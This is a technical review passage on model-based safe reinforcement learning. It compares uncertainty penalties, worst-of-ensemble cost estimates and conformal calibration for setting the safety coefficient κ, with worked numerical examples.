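Even the best terms indicate the size of an error only roughly. A penalty of κu is accurate only if u is proportional to the error, and linear correlation measures this better than rank correlation does. For the exploiting policies, the four better terms had linear correlations of 0.42 to 0.55 with squared error, so each accounted for 18% to 30% of its variation.

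The same terms are better at identifying the steps with the largest errors. A step whose error was among the largest 1% had a higher u than a randomly chosen other step about 92% of the time. But such steps are rare, so most flagged steps are still false alarms. The average precision, which is the share of flagged steps that are correct, averaged over different thresholds, was only 0.20 to 0.27, compared with 0.01 for random flagging.

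A planner that minimizes c + κu may do worse than these figures suggest, because its search also favors places where u is too small. The policies in the test were trained without a penalty, so their training did not reward finding such places.

*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) trains five networks to predict a policy's future cost directly, without a model of the environment, and uses the spread of their predictions as a penalty. To test whether missing data increases this spread, Hou and colleagues deleted one region of the training data for each of 15 fixed policies and retrained the networks. As a control, they retrained on equally small datasets without deleting that region. They then measured how well the spread identified the missing region in new episodes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Deleting the region raised the score by 0.168 in one comparison and 0.099 in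 the other, and most of the gain remained when the controls had added noise. Hou and colleagues caution that although missing data increases the spread, the spread isn't a general measure of error, since predictions can also differ for harmless reasons or agree because the networks share a bias.

### Units and scale

A value of κ has no meaning without the exact definition of u. For example, Hou and colleagues multiply the standard deviation by a small constant before applying the coefficient. Leaving out that constant while keeping the same coefficient would make the penalty 69.2 times stronger.

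Using a variance for u instead of a standard deviation concentrates the penalty on the steps with the most disagreement and barely penalizes small errors. If one action has ten times the disagreement of another, its standard deviation is ten times as large, but its variance is a hundred times as large. The variance also shrinks faster as n grows, roughly as 1/n instead of 1/√n. Errors in the lemma add up in proportion to their size, which favors the standard deviation, but experimental results are mixed. When Lu and colleagues searched automatically for good settings, the total variance never performed well on Hopper but brought significant gains on HalfCheetah.

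Disagreement in PlaNet's hidden states is small, and squaring makes it even smaller. Ma and colleagues therefore multiply their image-based term by a large constant so that its scale is similar to that of the HalfCheetah term. The constant is 10,000 in the text of their appendix but 100,000 in the table of settings. If the five means have a standard deviation of 0.01, their variance is 0.0001, so u is 1 with the smaller constant and 10 with the larger one. The starting value of κ in this task, 0.1, then gives a penalty of either 0.1 or 1 per step. A reader can't compare this κ with the starting value of 1.0 on HalfCheetah, where the constant is 1, let alone with a κ from another paper.

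The size of ‖σ‖ also depends on the number, units and choice of coordinates. If each of d coordinates has the same standard deviation σ, then ‖σ‖ is σ√d, or about 4.1σ for the 17 coordinates of HalfCheetah. Expressing one coordinate in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its standard deviation by 1,000 unless the designer rescales the data. A coordinate with no effect on the cost, such as battery temperature, adds as much to ‖σ‖ as the distance to a wall if the two have the same standard deviation.

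Terms that take a maximum also grow with the size of the ensemble. If the means are independent normal draws, the largest difference between any two averages 2.33 standard deviations for five models and 3.08 for ten, so going from five to ten makes this penalty about a third larger at the same κ. Lu and colleagues found that the total standard deviation and variance changed least as they added models.

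The penalty also grows with the length of the plan, because the planner sums u over all the steps. With u = 0.1 at every step, the 30-step plans that Ma and colleagues use for HalfCheetah receive a penalty of 3κ, and the 12-step plans for car racing receive 1.2κ. Summing is right if the model's errors all go in the same direction. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, their typical total over 30 steps is only about 5.5 times a single error, so the sum penalizes long plans too much.

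Lu and colleagues report that errors along a simulated run come in spikes that the model can recover from. But they reset the real simulator to the model's state at each step, so their test measured single-step errors and left out the gradual drift away from the real path. Frauenknecht and colleagues guard against that drift by adding up the uncertainty along a run and stopping the simulation when the total passes a threshold.

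### Yes-or-no costs

In many tasks the cost of a step is either 0 or 1, and adding κu to it would give a number that is neither. For these tasks, Ma and colleagues train a network to output the log odds that the cost is 1, so an output of 0 means a probability of 50%. They add the uncertainty to this output and set the cost to 1 if the sum is above zero. Their formula adds u without κ. This is probably a misprint, since different fixed values of κ gave very different results in car racing, where the cost is 0 or 1.

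With κu = 0, a step counts as costly if its predicted cost probability is above 50%. This threshold falls to 12% with κu = 2 and to 1.8% with κu = 4. The penalised cost of a step cannot exceed 1, so even a huge u cannot produce totals as large as those of the theoretical gridworld penalty.

The threshold has the disadvantage of discarding the probabilities. Without a penalty, a plan with 12 steps that each have a 40% chance of being costly has a predicted cost of 0, although its expected cost is 4.8. Part of the penalty therefore compensates for rounding rather than for the model's uncertainty. Kahn and colleagues avoided this in their collision experiments by converting the raised score back into a probability.

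*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses no coefficient. Its method, PROCO, trains seven models on recorded data and keeps the five that best predict held-out data. It marks a simulated step as costly if any of the five predicts an unsafe next state, so the number of models takes the place of κ. If each model independently had a 10% chance of a false alarm, the rule would mark 41% of safe steps with five models and 65% with ten. PROCO applies the rule to each step separately, whereas other methods use the worst-case model over a whole trajectory.

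Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 simulated tasks after removing every violation from the training data. With PROCO added, an existing offline method produced safe policies in 15 tasks, whereas the method alone produced none. The average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14 on a normalised scale. The experiments do not show how much the five-model rule contributed, because none replaced it with a single model's prediction.

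A designer can also set a threshold on the epistemic uncertainty itself. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) treat any simulated step above the threshold as a failure, just like a crash. A low predicted cost then can't offset high uncertainty, whereas it can when the planner adds the two. On a simulated walking robot and a cart balancing a pole, their agent had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the methods they compared it with.

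The threshold depends on units just as κ does. Eisele and colleagues measure uncertainty by an entropy, which for a single coordinate depends on the variance ab/(a + b), where a is the predicted noise variance and b is the variance between the models. This variance never exceeds a, so when the predicted noise is tiny, even wide disagreement between the models gives a low entropy. The threshold therefore has to suit the noise level of the task.

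### Errors that all the models share

The coefficient multiplies only the uncertainty that u measures. If all the models make the same mistake with the same confidence, u is close to zero and so is the penalty.

Suppose a delivery robot has recorded 10,000 stops at a crossing, all on dry pavement. Its sensors measure position and speed but not temperature. On the first icy morning, braking at the usual point would send it into the road, at a cost of 10 against a limit of 5. All five models predict that it will stop in time, at a cost of 0, and u is 0.01. With κ = 5, the penalised cost is only 0.05, and κ would have to exceed 500 for the plan to be rejected. The robot has carried out this plan so often that its u is among the smallest, so a κ that large would also reject almost every other plan, whatever its predicted cost. If u were exactly zero, no value of κ would reject the plan.

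Using a different uncertainty term does not help. The dry stops were nearly identical, so the predicted standard deviations are small. The count-based term 1/√n is also 0.01, and the posterior variance of a Gaussian process is low because the new inputs match the old ones. This does not contradict the theorem for finite problems, which assumes that the data comes from the environment where the agent will act.

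A camera that showed the ice would at least make the input unfamiliar. Disagreement might then rise, but Lu and colleagues found that their uncertainty terms were less accurate at recognising inputs far from the training data than at recognising large errors. Sometimes the model's predictions for unfamiliar inputs were correct. They also note that neural networks can represent very different inputs in nearly the same way, which is a known weakness. In that case, the models would make much the same predictions for ice as for dry pavement, and their disagreement would stay low.

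Theoretical guarantees assume that shared errors do not occur. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* requires the true dynamics to lie within the stated range everywhere. Eisele and colleagues acknowledge that safety in the model carries over to reality only to the extent that the model is accurate where its uncertainty is low. Xue and colleagues first assume that the true next state is always among the ensemble's predictions, but they consider this rarely true in practice and also analyse a weaker version of the assumption.

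If a hazard is absent from the data, knowledge of it has to come from another source. Xue and colleagues give a language model a written description of what is dangerous and ask it to write the cost function as a short program. They also ask for a safety margin, which they check by requiring the program to mark between 10% and 30% of the safe data as unsafe. In one task, the described danger zone extends 0.3 metres from a hazard, and the final program extends it to 0.45 metres. For the delivery robot, such a program could mark the road as dangerous even if the data contained no accidents, but the models would still predict that the robot stops before reaching the road.

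## Taking the worst of several sampled models

A designer can avoid both the uncertainty term and its coefficient by comparing total costs directly. The agent draws N models that are all plausible given the data, predicts a plan's total cost Ĵᵢ in each of them, and requires

max(Ĵ₁, …, Ĵ_N) ≤ C

Suppose the cost limit is 20 and five plausible models predict costs of 14, 17, 15, 22 and 16 for a plan. The average is 16.8, but the plan fails because one model's prediction, 22, exceeds the limit.

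If the agent could check a plan against every plausible model, and the true model were among them, any plan that passed would be feasible in the real environment. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* treats the search for the worst plausible model as intractable and adds an uncertainty penalty to the predicted cost instead. Sampling a handful of models roughly approximates that search.

### How LAMBDA estimates cost

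*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) applies this rule to simulated robots that navigate by camera. Its agent, LAMBDA (the name is unrelated to the multiplier λ), uses the same type of model as PlaNet. It samples N = 5 versions of the model from an approximate posterior, a probability distribution over the network's weights given the data.

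The posterior comes from SWAG, a method that Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) introduced in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. Training moves a network's weights in small, noisy steps. SWAG records the weights along the way and fits a normal distribution to them. The mean is the average of the recorded weights, and the covariance combines each weight's own variance with a few directions in which many weights vary together. Each draw from this distribution is a complete network. LAMBDA gives recent weights more influence because its data keeps changing during training. It also varies the learning rate in cycles so that the recorded weights span a wider range. Sampling networks this way takes less memory and computation than training five separate ones.

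At each update, LAMBDA takes 32 recorded sequences of 50 steps and uses all 1,600 states as starting points. From each state, it runs the current policy for 15 steps in each of the five models. A separate network, called a critic, estimates the cost after those 15 steps. This gives five estimates of future cost for each starting state, and LAMBDA keeps the largest.

The algorithm is more cautious than the formula at the top of this section. It picks the largest estimate for each starting state and then averages over states, and an average of maxima is never smaller than the largest of the five averages. It also trains the critic on these maxima, so the estimate of later cost is already pessimistic. Because it simulates each model only once per starting state, part of the spread comes from chance. In a random environment, five copies of a perfect model would still give different estimates.

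The last step enforces the limit with an augmented Lagrangian. If Ĵₘₐₓ is the resulting estimate, LAMBDA updates the multiplier by

λ ← max(0, λ + μ(Ĵₘₐₓ − C))

where μ is a step size that grows slowly during training. With λ = 2, μ = 0.1, an estimate of 30 and a limit of 25, λ rises to 2.5. The objective for the policy also contains a quadratic term, (μ/2)(Ĵₘₐₓ − C)², whose effect is that the policy update already weighs cost by 2.5 rather than 2. Such multipliers can oscillate, but they do not change how pessimistic the cost estimate is.

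### Evidence that the pessimism helps

As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with obstacles, with a cost limit of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. At the end of training, LAMBDA's average cost per episode was between 9.1 and 23.1, so it met the limit in all six tasks, which none of the three model-free methods they compared it with did. Over the whole of training, however, its average cost was 0.036 per step, or 36 per episode, and it exceeded the limit in five of the six tasks.

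The LAMBDA paper tested the worst-case rule by replacing the largest of the five cost estimates with their average. It reports the results only as learning curves, and describes the averaging version as less safe and generally worse at the tasks. The averaging version failed completely at the button-pressing task, where LAMBDA reached a reward of 5.4 at a cost of 21.7. But it also averaged the reward estimates, whereas LAMBDA uses the largest of five to encourage exploration. The failure may therefore be due to the lost optimism about reward and not to the change in the cost estimate.

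Later experiments changed only how the agent handled cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) required every sampled model to satisfy the cost limit and compared this with a version that used only the mean prediction. On two simulated balancing tasks with Gaussian processes, only the mean version broke the limit, and it did so on both tasks. With ensembles of five neural networks on five harder tasks, the full version stayed within the limit in all 25 runs per task and earned similar rewards. When the two versions drove a remote-controlled race car around an obstacle for 75 episodes, with three repetitions, the mean version again had higher costs. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) had found the same on the two balancing tasks, although there the cautious agent earned less reward.

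### The number of models is a hidden coefficient

The rule has no κ, but N sets the size of the margin. If the predicted totals are normally distributed, N determines how many standard deviations the largest lies above their mean, on average. Adding that number of standard deviations to the mean would give the same average margin, so it is the equivalent κ.

| Models N | Average margin, in standard deviations | Chance that the true cost exceeds all N predictions |
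|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 17% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.1% |

The last column is 1/(N + 1). It applies to a plan chosen in advance and assumes that the true environment is like a random draw from the posterior. The true cost is then equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 values, whatever their distribution.

It takes about 61 models to double the margin that five models give, and about 440 to reach a margin of 3. The margin is also random. With five models its standard deviation is 0.67, so whether a plan passes can depend on which models were drawn.

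The planner's search makes both problems worse. In the earlier example, 100 plans each truly cost 30 and the limit is 25. If the posterior mean of each plan's cost is off by a standard deviation of 5, and the sampled models scatter around that mean with the same standard deviation, then with five models each unsafe plan has a 3.5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of the 100 passes is 97%. A fixed margin of 1.16 standard deviations would let through only 1.5% of the plans, because the margin from sampled models is sometimes smaller by chance. With 100 models, the chance that any plan passes is still about 5%, compared with 0.3% for a fixed margin with κ = 3.

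Vignola and colleagues prove a guarantee that does not treat the true environment as a random draw. It requires enough models for at least one to be close to the true dynamics everywhere. If a sampled function has a probability q of being close enough in one coordinate of the state, it has a probability qᵈ of being close in all d coordinates, so the number of models has to satisfy

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − qᵈ)

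where δ is the accepted probability of failure. With q = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, 59 models are enough for one coordinate, but four coordinates take about 480,000. The theorem also lowers the cost limit to cover the remaining difference between the closest model and reality, by an amount that grows with the square of the episode length. A margin set by a formula has therefore returned.

Vignola and colleagues use 30 models with Gaussian processes and five with neural networks, though the guarantee does not cover the networks. On one task, five networks were already enough for safety, and adding more moved the cost further below the limit and slightly reduced the reward, as a larger κ would.

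### Whole plans and single steps

Summing an uncertainty penalty over the steps penalizes long plans too heavily when the prediction errors at different steps cancel out. LAMBDA avoids this by comparing the sampled models on their total predicted cost.

Suppose a plan has H steps and the models' cost predictions have a standard deviation of s at each step. A penalty with u = s adds κHs to the plan's predicted cost. The standard deviation of the total cost is √H × s if the errors are independent across steps, and Hs if each model makes the same error at every step. For 15 steps and s = 0.1, a penalty with κ = 1 adds 1.5 in both cases, while the largest of five models' totals is on average 0.45 above the mean in the independent case and 1.7 above it in the shared case.

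So for κ above 1.16, the penalty is more conservative than taking the worst of five models in both cases. For κ below 1.16/√H, which is 0.30 for 15 steps, it is less conservative in both. Between these values, which method is more conservative depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. With κ = 1 and 15 steps, the two are equally conservative when the correlation between the errors at any two steps is about 0.72.

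The larger margin is not always better. In this example, κ = 1 gives a margin of 3.9 standard deviations of the total when errors are independent and one when they are shared. Over 1,000 steps, the margin for independent errors would grow to 32 standard deviations, while the margin for shared errors would still be one. Taking the worst of five models gives an average margin of 1.16 standard deviations in both cases. No single κ can suit both kinds of error, and a designer rarely knows which kind a new plan will have.

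A model that is wrong about a state is wrong in the same way on each visit, so its errors are partly shared across time steps. In *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) predicted where a simulated car might go during a lane change. A method that ignored this sharing and assumed the worst error afresh at every step produced a region that grew exponentially and became useless within 14 steps. By sampling whole dynamics functions and following each one throughout, they obtained a usable region over 51 steps, although the tightest version took 20 million samples, compared with 70 for a pendulum.

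This advantage depends on keeping each model for the whole plan. In their main experiments with Gaussian processes, Vignola and colleagues draw a new prediction at every step, which is faster but makes the errors independent. If the true errors are shared across steps, this gives the 15-step totals a spread of 0.39 when it should be 1.5. The shortcut did no visible harm on their two balancing tasks, where it never broke the limit. They also tried two versions that sample whole functions. One never broke the limit, and the other broke it slightly on one task.

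A planner can also take the worst case at each step. In *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) run each action sequence through four or five networks and count a step as a violation if any network predicts one. The estimated cost is the discounted sum of these violations. If five models each predict one collision, but at five different steps, this method counts five collisions before discounting, whereas taking the worst single model would count one.

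In the experiments, the difference hardly matters. The planner samples 500 eight-step sequences, discards those with a predicted violation, keeps up to 12 of the rest with the highest reward, and samples new sequences around them. The difference doesn't change which sequences are discarded, because a sum of maxima is zero exactly when every model's total is zero. It affects only the ranking when every sequence has a predicted violation, in which case the planner keeps the 12 with the lowest cost.

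On four Safety Gym tasks, this planner had between 7 and 231 violations in the first 10,000 training steps. Two other planners, which subtracted a large multiple of the cost from the reward, had between 104 and 746. But Liu and colleagues gave all three planners the same models and the same way of sampling trajectories, so the gap comes from discarding unsafe sequences, not from assuming the worst model.

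### No units to match, but no usable dial

The strongest practical argument for sampled models is that their predictions are already in units of cost, so a designer does not need to rescale hidden states by 10,000 or choose between a variance and a standard deviation. Disagreement between the models about battery temperature changes the totals only if it affects the cost. The estimate also can't exceed the largest cost that a model can predict, whereas the theoretical penalty in the gridworld can.

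The main weakness of taking the maximum is that the margin is hard to correct when it turns out to be wrong. Suppose five models predict a mean cost of 15 with a standard deviation of 5, the largest prediction is about 21, and the real cost is 40. Covering that error takes a margin of five standard deviations. A designer with a penalty on the total can raise κ to 5, but one who takes the maximum would need about two million models. Small corrections are also difficult because N must be a whole number, and going from one model to two raises the margin from 0 to 0.56 standard deviations. Each added model also makes planning slower. If the models share an error, as with the icy crossing, adding more from the same posterior does not reveal it.

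Researchers have switched from sampled models to penalties and back. ActSafe takes the worst of several sampled trajectories in its small experiments, but for camera images it uses a penalty of κu per step, with κ chosen by hand. As and colleagues report much lower costs than LAMBDA's and slightly lower reward. But they also replaced the augmented Lagrangian with a different optimiser, and ActSafe exceeded the cost limit when they put the old one back. Vignola and colleagues later returned to sampled models, arguing that penalties are often too conservative. Their agent earned more reward than the penalty-based method of *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, but it also explores differently, so neither comparison shows whether sampled models or penalties work better.

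A designer can combine the two ideas by applying Wu and colleagues' formula, the mean plus κ standard deviations, to the total costs that sampled models predict. This keeps the margin in units of cost, lets errors at different steps cancel, and allows a margin of any size without adding models. However, the designer must again choose κ.

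## Fixing the coefficient in advance

The simplest way to choose κ is to set it before training and keep it constant. A designer can calculate the value from a bound on the model's error, find it by trial and error, or fit it to the errors the model made in past episodes.

### A value from theory

For continuous problems, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* derives the coefficient

κ = C̄ · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √d)β/σ

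The uncertainty term u is the Euclidean norm of the vector of the model's epistemic standard deviations, one for each of the d state coordinates. C̄ is the larger of the maximum single-step cost and a bound on the Gaussian process's kernel. The factor γ/(1 − γ) accounts for how one wrong prediction affects the cost of all later steps. The true dynamics must lie within β standard deviations of the mean prediction. σ is the standard deviation of the environment's noise.

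With C̄ = 1, γ = 0.99, d = 17, β = 3 and σ = 0.1, κ is 99 × 5.12 × 30, or about 15,000. An uncertainty u of 0.001 then adds 15 to the cost of a step, although no real step costs more than 1. The penalty falls to 0.1 per step only if u is below 0.000007. If n measurements reduce each coordinate's standard deviation to 0.1/√n, reaching that level takes about four billion measurements at every state and action on the agent's path.

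A tighter derivation gives a smaller κ. Under the same assumptions, the true mean is within 3u of the predicted mean. Two normal distributions whose means differ by at most that much, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, have a total variation distance of at most 12u. The cost simulation lemma multiplies this by 99, which gives a κ of about 1,200, still far too large for most tasks. The published formula gives a value 13 times larger because it uses a looser bound on the distance and includes a factor of 1 + √d that is unnecessary for the lemma.

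The designer also has to know β and σ, and the theory assumes that the noise is normally distributed and equally strong everywhere. If the chosen β is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. The paper's experiments use ensembles of neural networks, for which the theory does not provide a β.

A robot trained entirely in simulation needs a margin for the difference between the simulator and reality. The usual precaution is domain randomisation, which varies physical properties such as mass and motor strength between simulated runs. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows with a small example that this can fail even when every simulator is nearly right. The agent chooses one of two actions, and each may lead to a state that costs 1 at every later step. The action with more reward leads there with probability 0.6 in every simulator and 0.7 in reality. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the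 predicted cost is 59.4 and the true cost is 69.3, so the action meets a limit of 59.4 in simulation but exceeds it in reality.

Their method, SPiDR, adds to each step the penalty

γL/(1 − γ) · D(s, a)

D is the Wasserstein distance between the real next-state distribution and that of the simulator furthest from it. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. L is an upper bound on how much a policy's future cost can change per unit of distance between states.

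This formula also gives a larger penalty than necessary. In the example, L is 100 and D is 0.1 at the first step and 0 afterwards. A penalty of γLD is 9.9, which is exactly the gap between true and predicted cost, whereas the published formula gives 990. The underlying lemma multiplies an average over time steps by 1/(1 − γ) to get a total. The penalised cost is already a sum over steps, so including the factor again makes the penalty 100 times too large.

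The extra factor matters little in practice, because neither L nor D is known. As and colleagues note that estimating them would take data from the real system, which the robot does not have before it is deployed. They therefore replace the whole penalty with κv, where v is the variance of the next states that n randomised simulators produce, added up over the coordinates. Their theorem states that, with high probability,

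D ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

where ε limits how far reality may be from the average of the simulators. Adding simulators shrinks the last two terms but not C₂ε. A multiple of v can cover that term only if v never gets close to zero, so the theorem assumes a minimum spread among the simulated next states. Some of the constants also depend on the number of possible states, which is infinite for a robot with continuous positions. The theorem gives a reason to penalise v, but a designer can't calculate κ from it.

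### Choosing by trial

Researchers can try several coefficients in simulation, where violations are harmless. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* does this for its algorithm, SOOPER, on CartpoleSwingup, in which a cart must swing a pole upright without leaving the permitted part of its track. With larger coefficients, the agent consistently stayed within the limit and earned only slightly less reward than with smaller ones.

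SOOPER tolerates a large κ unusually well because it has a safe policy to fall back on. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to the penalised cost of taking that action and following the safe policy from then on. If the sum reaches the limit, the safe policy takes over for the rest of the episode. At worst, an excessive κ makes the agent follow the safe policy all the time. Without such a policy, a planner may have no feasible plan. The sweep on this one task is therefore weak evidence of how sensitive other methods are to κ. Ma and colleagues found that results differed greatly between fixed values in their experiments.

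Setting κ by trial and error is much less attractive on a real machine, because the usual sign that κ is too small is a constraint violation. The best reason to fix κ in advance is that some robots, such as those SPiDR is intended for, must be safe the first time they run outside the simulator. Before that run there are no real costs to observe, so any rule that adjusts κ from observed costs would act too late.

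To choose κ for two real robots, As and colleagues first record the typical size of the uncertainty v during training in simulation. They then pick a range of coefficients for which the penalty κv is about 1, similar to the largest cost of a step. If v is typically 0.02, for example, κ is around 50. Finally, they run the policy trained with the largest κ on the real robot, then policies trained with smaller values until the real cost is close to the limit.

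The last step uses real costs, but only to recover reward. If the first κ is large enough, the robot is safe from the start, and the search can stop before it reaches a value that is too small. However, the rule κv ≈ 1 matches the penalty to the size of the cost, not to the simulator's error, so As and colleagues rely on the designer's knowledge of the simulator to make the first value large enough. Stopping at the right place is also difficult when each coefficient gets only a few real trials, because their average cost is uncertain.

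As and colleagues used two robots, a fast remote-controlled car and a four-legged Unitree Go1, and ran each policy five times on the car and ten times on the Go1. The Go1's cost was 1 whenever a joint came too close to the end of its range. With the penalty, both robots stayed within the cost limit. With domain randomisation alone, they met it in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality. For the car, the researchers tested penalty coefficients of 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65, and report that with 45 it both met the limit and reached its goal.

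Lowering the cost limit in simulation instead of adding a penalty reduced the car's real cost, but the cost still exceeded the original limit, even when the simulated limit was 0. With a limit of 0, the optimiser could not find a policy that satisfied the constraint in simulation either. The failure is therefore partly due to the optimiser, but it is also consistent with the earlier delivery robot example, where no choice of limit led to the best safe route.

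In simulated tests, the agent trained in one set of simulators and ran in a different one. SPiDR met the limit in all six tasks, while domain randomisation alone met it in none. In the simulated car task, the training simulators all shared the error of leaving out the forces on the tyres. SPiDR was still safe, but the version without a penalty remained unsafe even when its throttle setting varied across four times the usual range. A high v does not indicate that tyre forces are missing, but it may have kept the car away from fast manoeuvres in which they matter.

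The right value varies greatly between tasks. On CartpoleBalance, where a cart must keep a pole upright, 0.6 was the setting that met the limit for every range of motor strengths, though it lost some reward. The car's value of 45 is 75 times as large, but some of this difference is due to units.

### Fitting the coefficient to past errors

If the agent has already run in the real environment, the designer can measure how far off the predictions were. For each past episode, the designer subtracts predicted cost from true cost and divides the difference by the sum of u over the episode. The result is the smallest κ that would have covered that episode's error. Here are four of 20 invented episodes.

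| Predicted cost | True cost | Summed u | Excess divided by summed u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 11 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 20 | 32 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 17 | 19 | 2 | 1.0 |

If 2.4 is the largest of the 20 ratios, the designer sets κ = 2.4. A new plan with a predicted cost of 14 and a summed u of 3 then has a penalised cost of 21.2, which is within a limit of 25. With a summed u of 5, the penalised cost would be 26, which exceeds the limit.

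This applies conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that use past errors to set margins for new cases. It assumes nothing about the distribution of the errors, but the new episode must be exchangeable with the 20 old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 21 is equally likely. The new ratio then has a 1/21 chance of being the largest, so the penalised cost covers the true cost about 95% of the time. Coverage of 99% requires at least 99 past episodes.

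The 95% coverage is an average over all the sets of 20 episodes the designer might have had. There is a 12% chance that the designer's 20 episodes give a κ that covers less than 90% of new episodes.

The cost of a single episode also depends on chance, whereas the constraint limits the expected cost. Suppose a model is perfect, episode costs vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 5, and the summed u is 1. The largest excess in 20 episodes averages 9.3, so the designer would set κ to about 9 despite the perfect model. Averaging several episodes of each policy reduces this effect but requires more data.

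Steps within an episode are not independent, so 20 episodes of 1,000 steps count as 20 cases, not 20,000. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) calibrates its uncertainty set on whole trajectories for this reason.

A single κ also assumes that u is too small or too large by the same factor everywhere. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested this on a published walking-robot model that uses ensemble disagreement as a penalty on reward. The disagreement ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps. But only 4.6% of the errors were within one standard deviation, compared with the 68% expected of a well-calibrated normal prediction. The main reason is that the software feeds the average prediction back to every ensemble member at each step, so their disagreement does not build up as the real error does. When each member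 continued from its own predictions instead, 33% of the errors were within one standard deviation.

Singh then rescaled the disagreement separately for each prediction length, using nine episodes to choose the factors and a tenth episode to test them. This restored the proportion of errors within one standard deviation but not within two. A factor that suits typical errors can therefore be too small for the large errors that a safety margin has to cover. The test used one robot and one gait, and Singh did not train a policy with the rescaled values.

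Rescaling can serve purposes other than safety. *UNIQ* (2026) divides ensemble disagreement by a high quantile of the errors on held-out data so that the result is comparable between tasks. If those errors double while the disagreement stays the same, the rescaled uncertainty halves, whereas the ratio in the table would double, as a safety margin should.

### How planning breaks the calibration

The planner's search alone makes new episodes unlike the old ones. Suppose that u equals the standard deviation of each plan's prediction error, that the errors are normal and independent, and that the largest of the 20 past ratios was 1.87, its expected value. For a plan chosen without looking at the predictions, the penalised cost is at least the true cost 97% of the time. If the planner instead compares 100 plans with the same true cost and the same u, and picks the one with the lowest predicted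 cost, this probability falls to 4%.

If the same search had also picked the 20 past plans, their ratios would include the search's effect and the coverage would be right, but only until κ, the model or the policy changed. A new κ leads the planner to different plans, refitting the model changes its errors, and each new policy may visit states where u understates the error more than before. Because the agent collects data in order to change its policy, the old episodes soon stop being representative.

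*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) calibrates error bounds for planning with a learned model on recordings of expert behaviour. It argues for the assumption that the planner will meet similar transitions, which is plausible as long as the planner stays close to what the experts did. However, the models were trained on the same recordings, and a model's errors tend to be smaller on its training data than on new data.

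### Calibrating the decisions directly

The designer can also choose κ by the costs of the resulting decisions and leave the prediction errors aside. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, describe a version for a fixed set of n past cases, alongside their main method, which updates the setting after every decision. Each case has a loss between 0 and 1. In terms of κ, their rule is to choose the smallest value for which the average loss is at most

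ε − (1 − ε)/n

The expected loss of the next case is then at most ε. The subtracted term allows for the next case having the largest possible loss.

Unlike the ratio method, this rule can control expected cost. If an episode has 1,000 steps that each cost at most 1, and the limit on total cost is 25, dividing both the total and the limit by 1,000 gives a loss of at most 1 and ε = 0.025. With 100 past episodes, the average loss has to be at most 0.01525, or a cost of 15.25 per episode. With fewer than 39 episodes, the threshold is negative, so no κ can meet it.

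The cases must again be exchangeable, and the designer must know what each past case would have cost under every κ considered. A record of one policy's episodes does not contain these counterfactual costs, and Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that needing them restricts the method. A simulator can supply them, but its errors then affect the choice of κ.

The rule also assumes that the loss never rises as the setting becomes more cautious, but a larger κ can raise the true cost. Suppose the delivery robot from the first section has a fifth route, a riverside path with a reward of 6, a predicted cost of 20 and u = 0.1. The path is icy, which none of the models predict, and its true cost is 40. With κ between 0.8 and 4, the robot takes the main road, at a true cost of 23. With κ = 5, the main road's penalised cost is 25.5, so the robot takes the riverside path and the true cost rises to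 40.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) notes that the standard method can fail arbitrarily badly when the loss is not monotonic. It proves a weaker guarantee that depends on stability, meaning how little the chosen setting changes when the data changes slightly. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) limit the choice to m candidate values and show that, with n cases, the expected loss can exceed the target by an amount on the order of √(ln m / n). Before any constant factor, this excess for 20 candidates is about 0.17 with 100 cases, nearly seven times the target of 0.025, and about 0.017 with 10,000 cases.

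### Correcting for a change of policy

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) address both the change of policy and the risk that does not fall steadily. They point out that an agent knows how likely each of its policies is to choose an action, even though it does not know how the world will respond. The agent can therefore reweight past cases to represent a new policy.

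Their method starts from a safe policy and an untested optimised policy. It caps each action's probability under the optimised policy at b times its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Raising b moves the resulting policy from the safe one towards the optimised one. The method calibrates b instead of κ.

Suppose the safe policy chooses a slow action 90% of the time and a fast one 10% of the time, while the optimised policy chooses them 20% and 80% of the time. The slow action causes a violation in 1% of cases and the fast one in 10%, and the designer accepts up to 5% overall. With b = 1, the capped probabilities are 0.2 for the slow action and 0.1 for the fast one, which rescale to 67% and 33%. Each past fast action then counts 3.3 times and each slow one 0.74 times, and the estimated risk is 4%. With b = 2, each action has a probability of 50%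 and the estimated risk is 5.5%, which exceeds the designer's limit.

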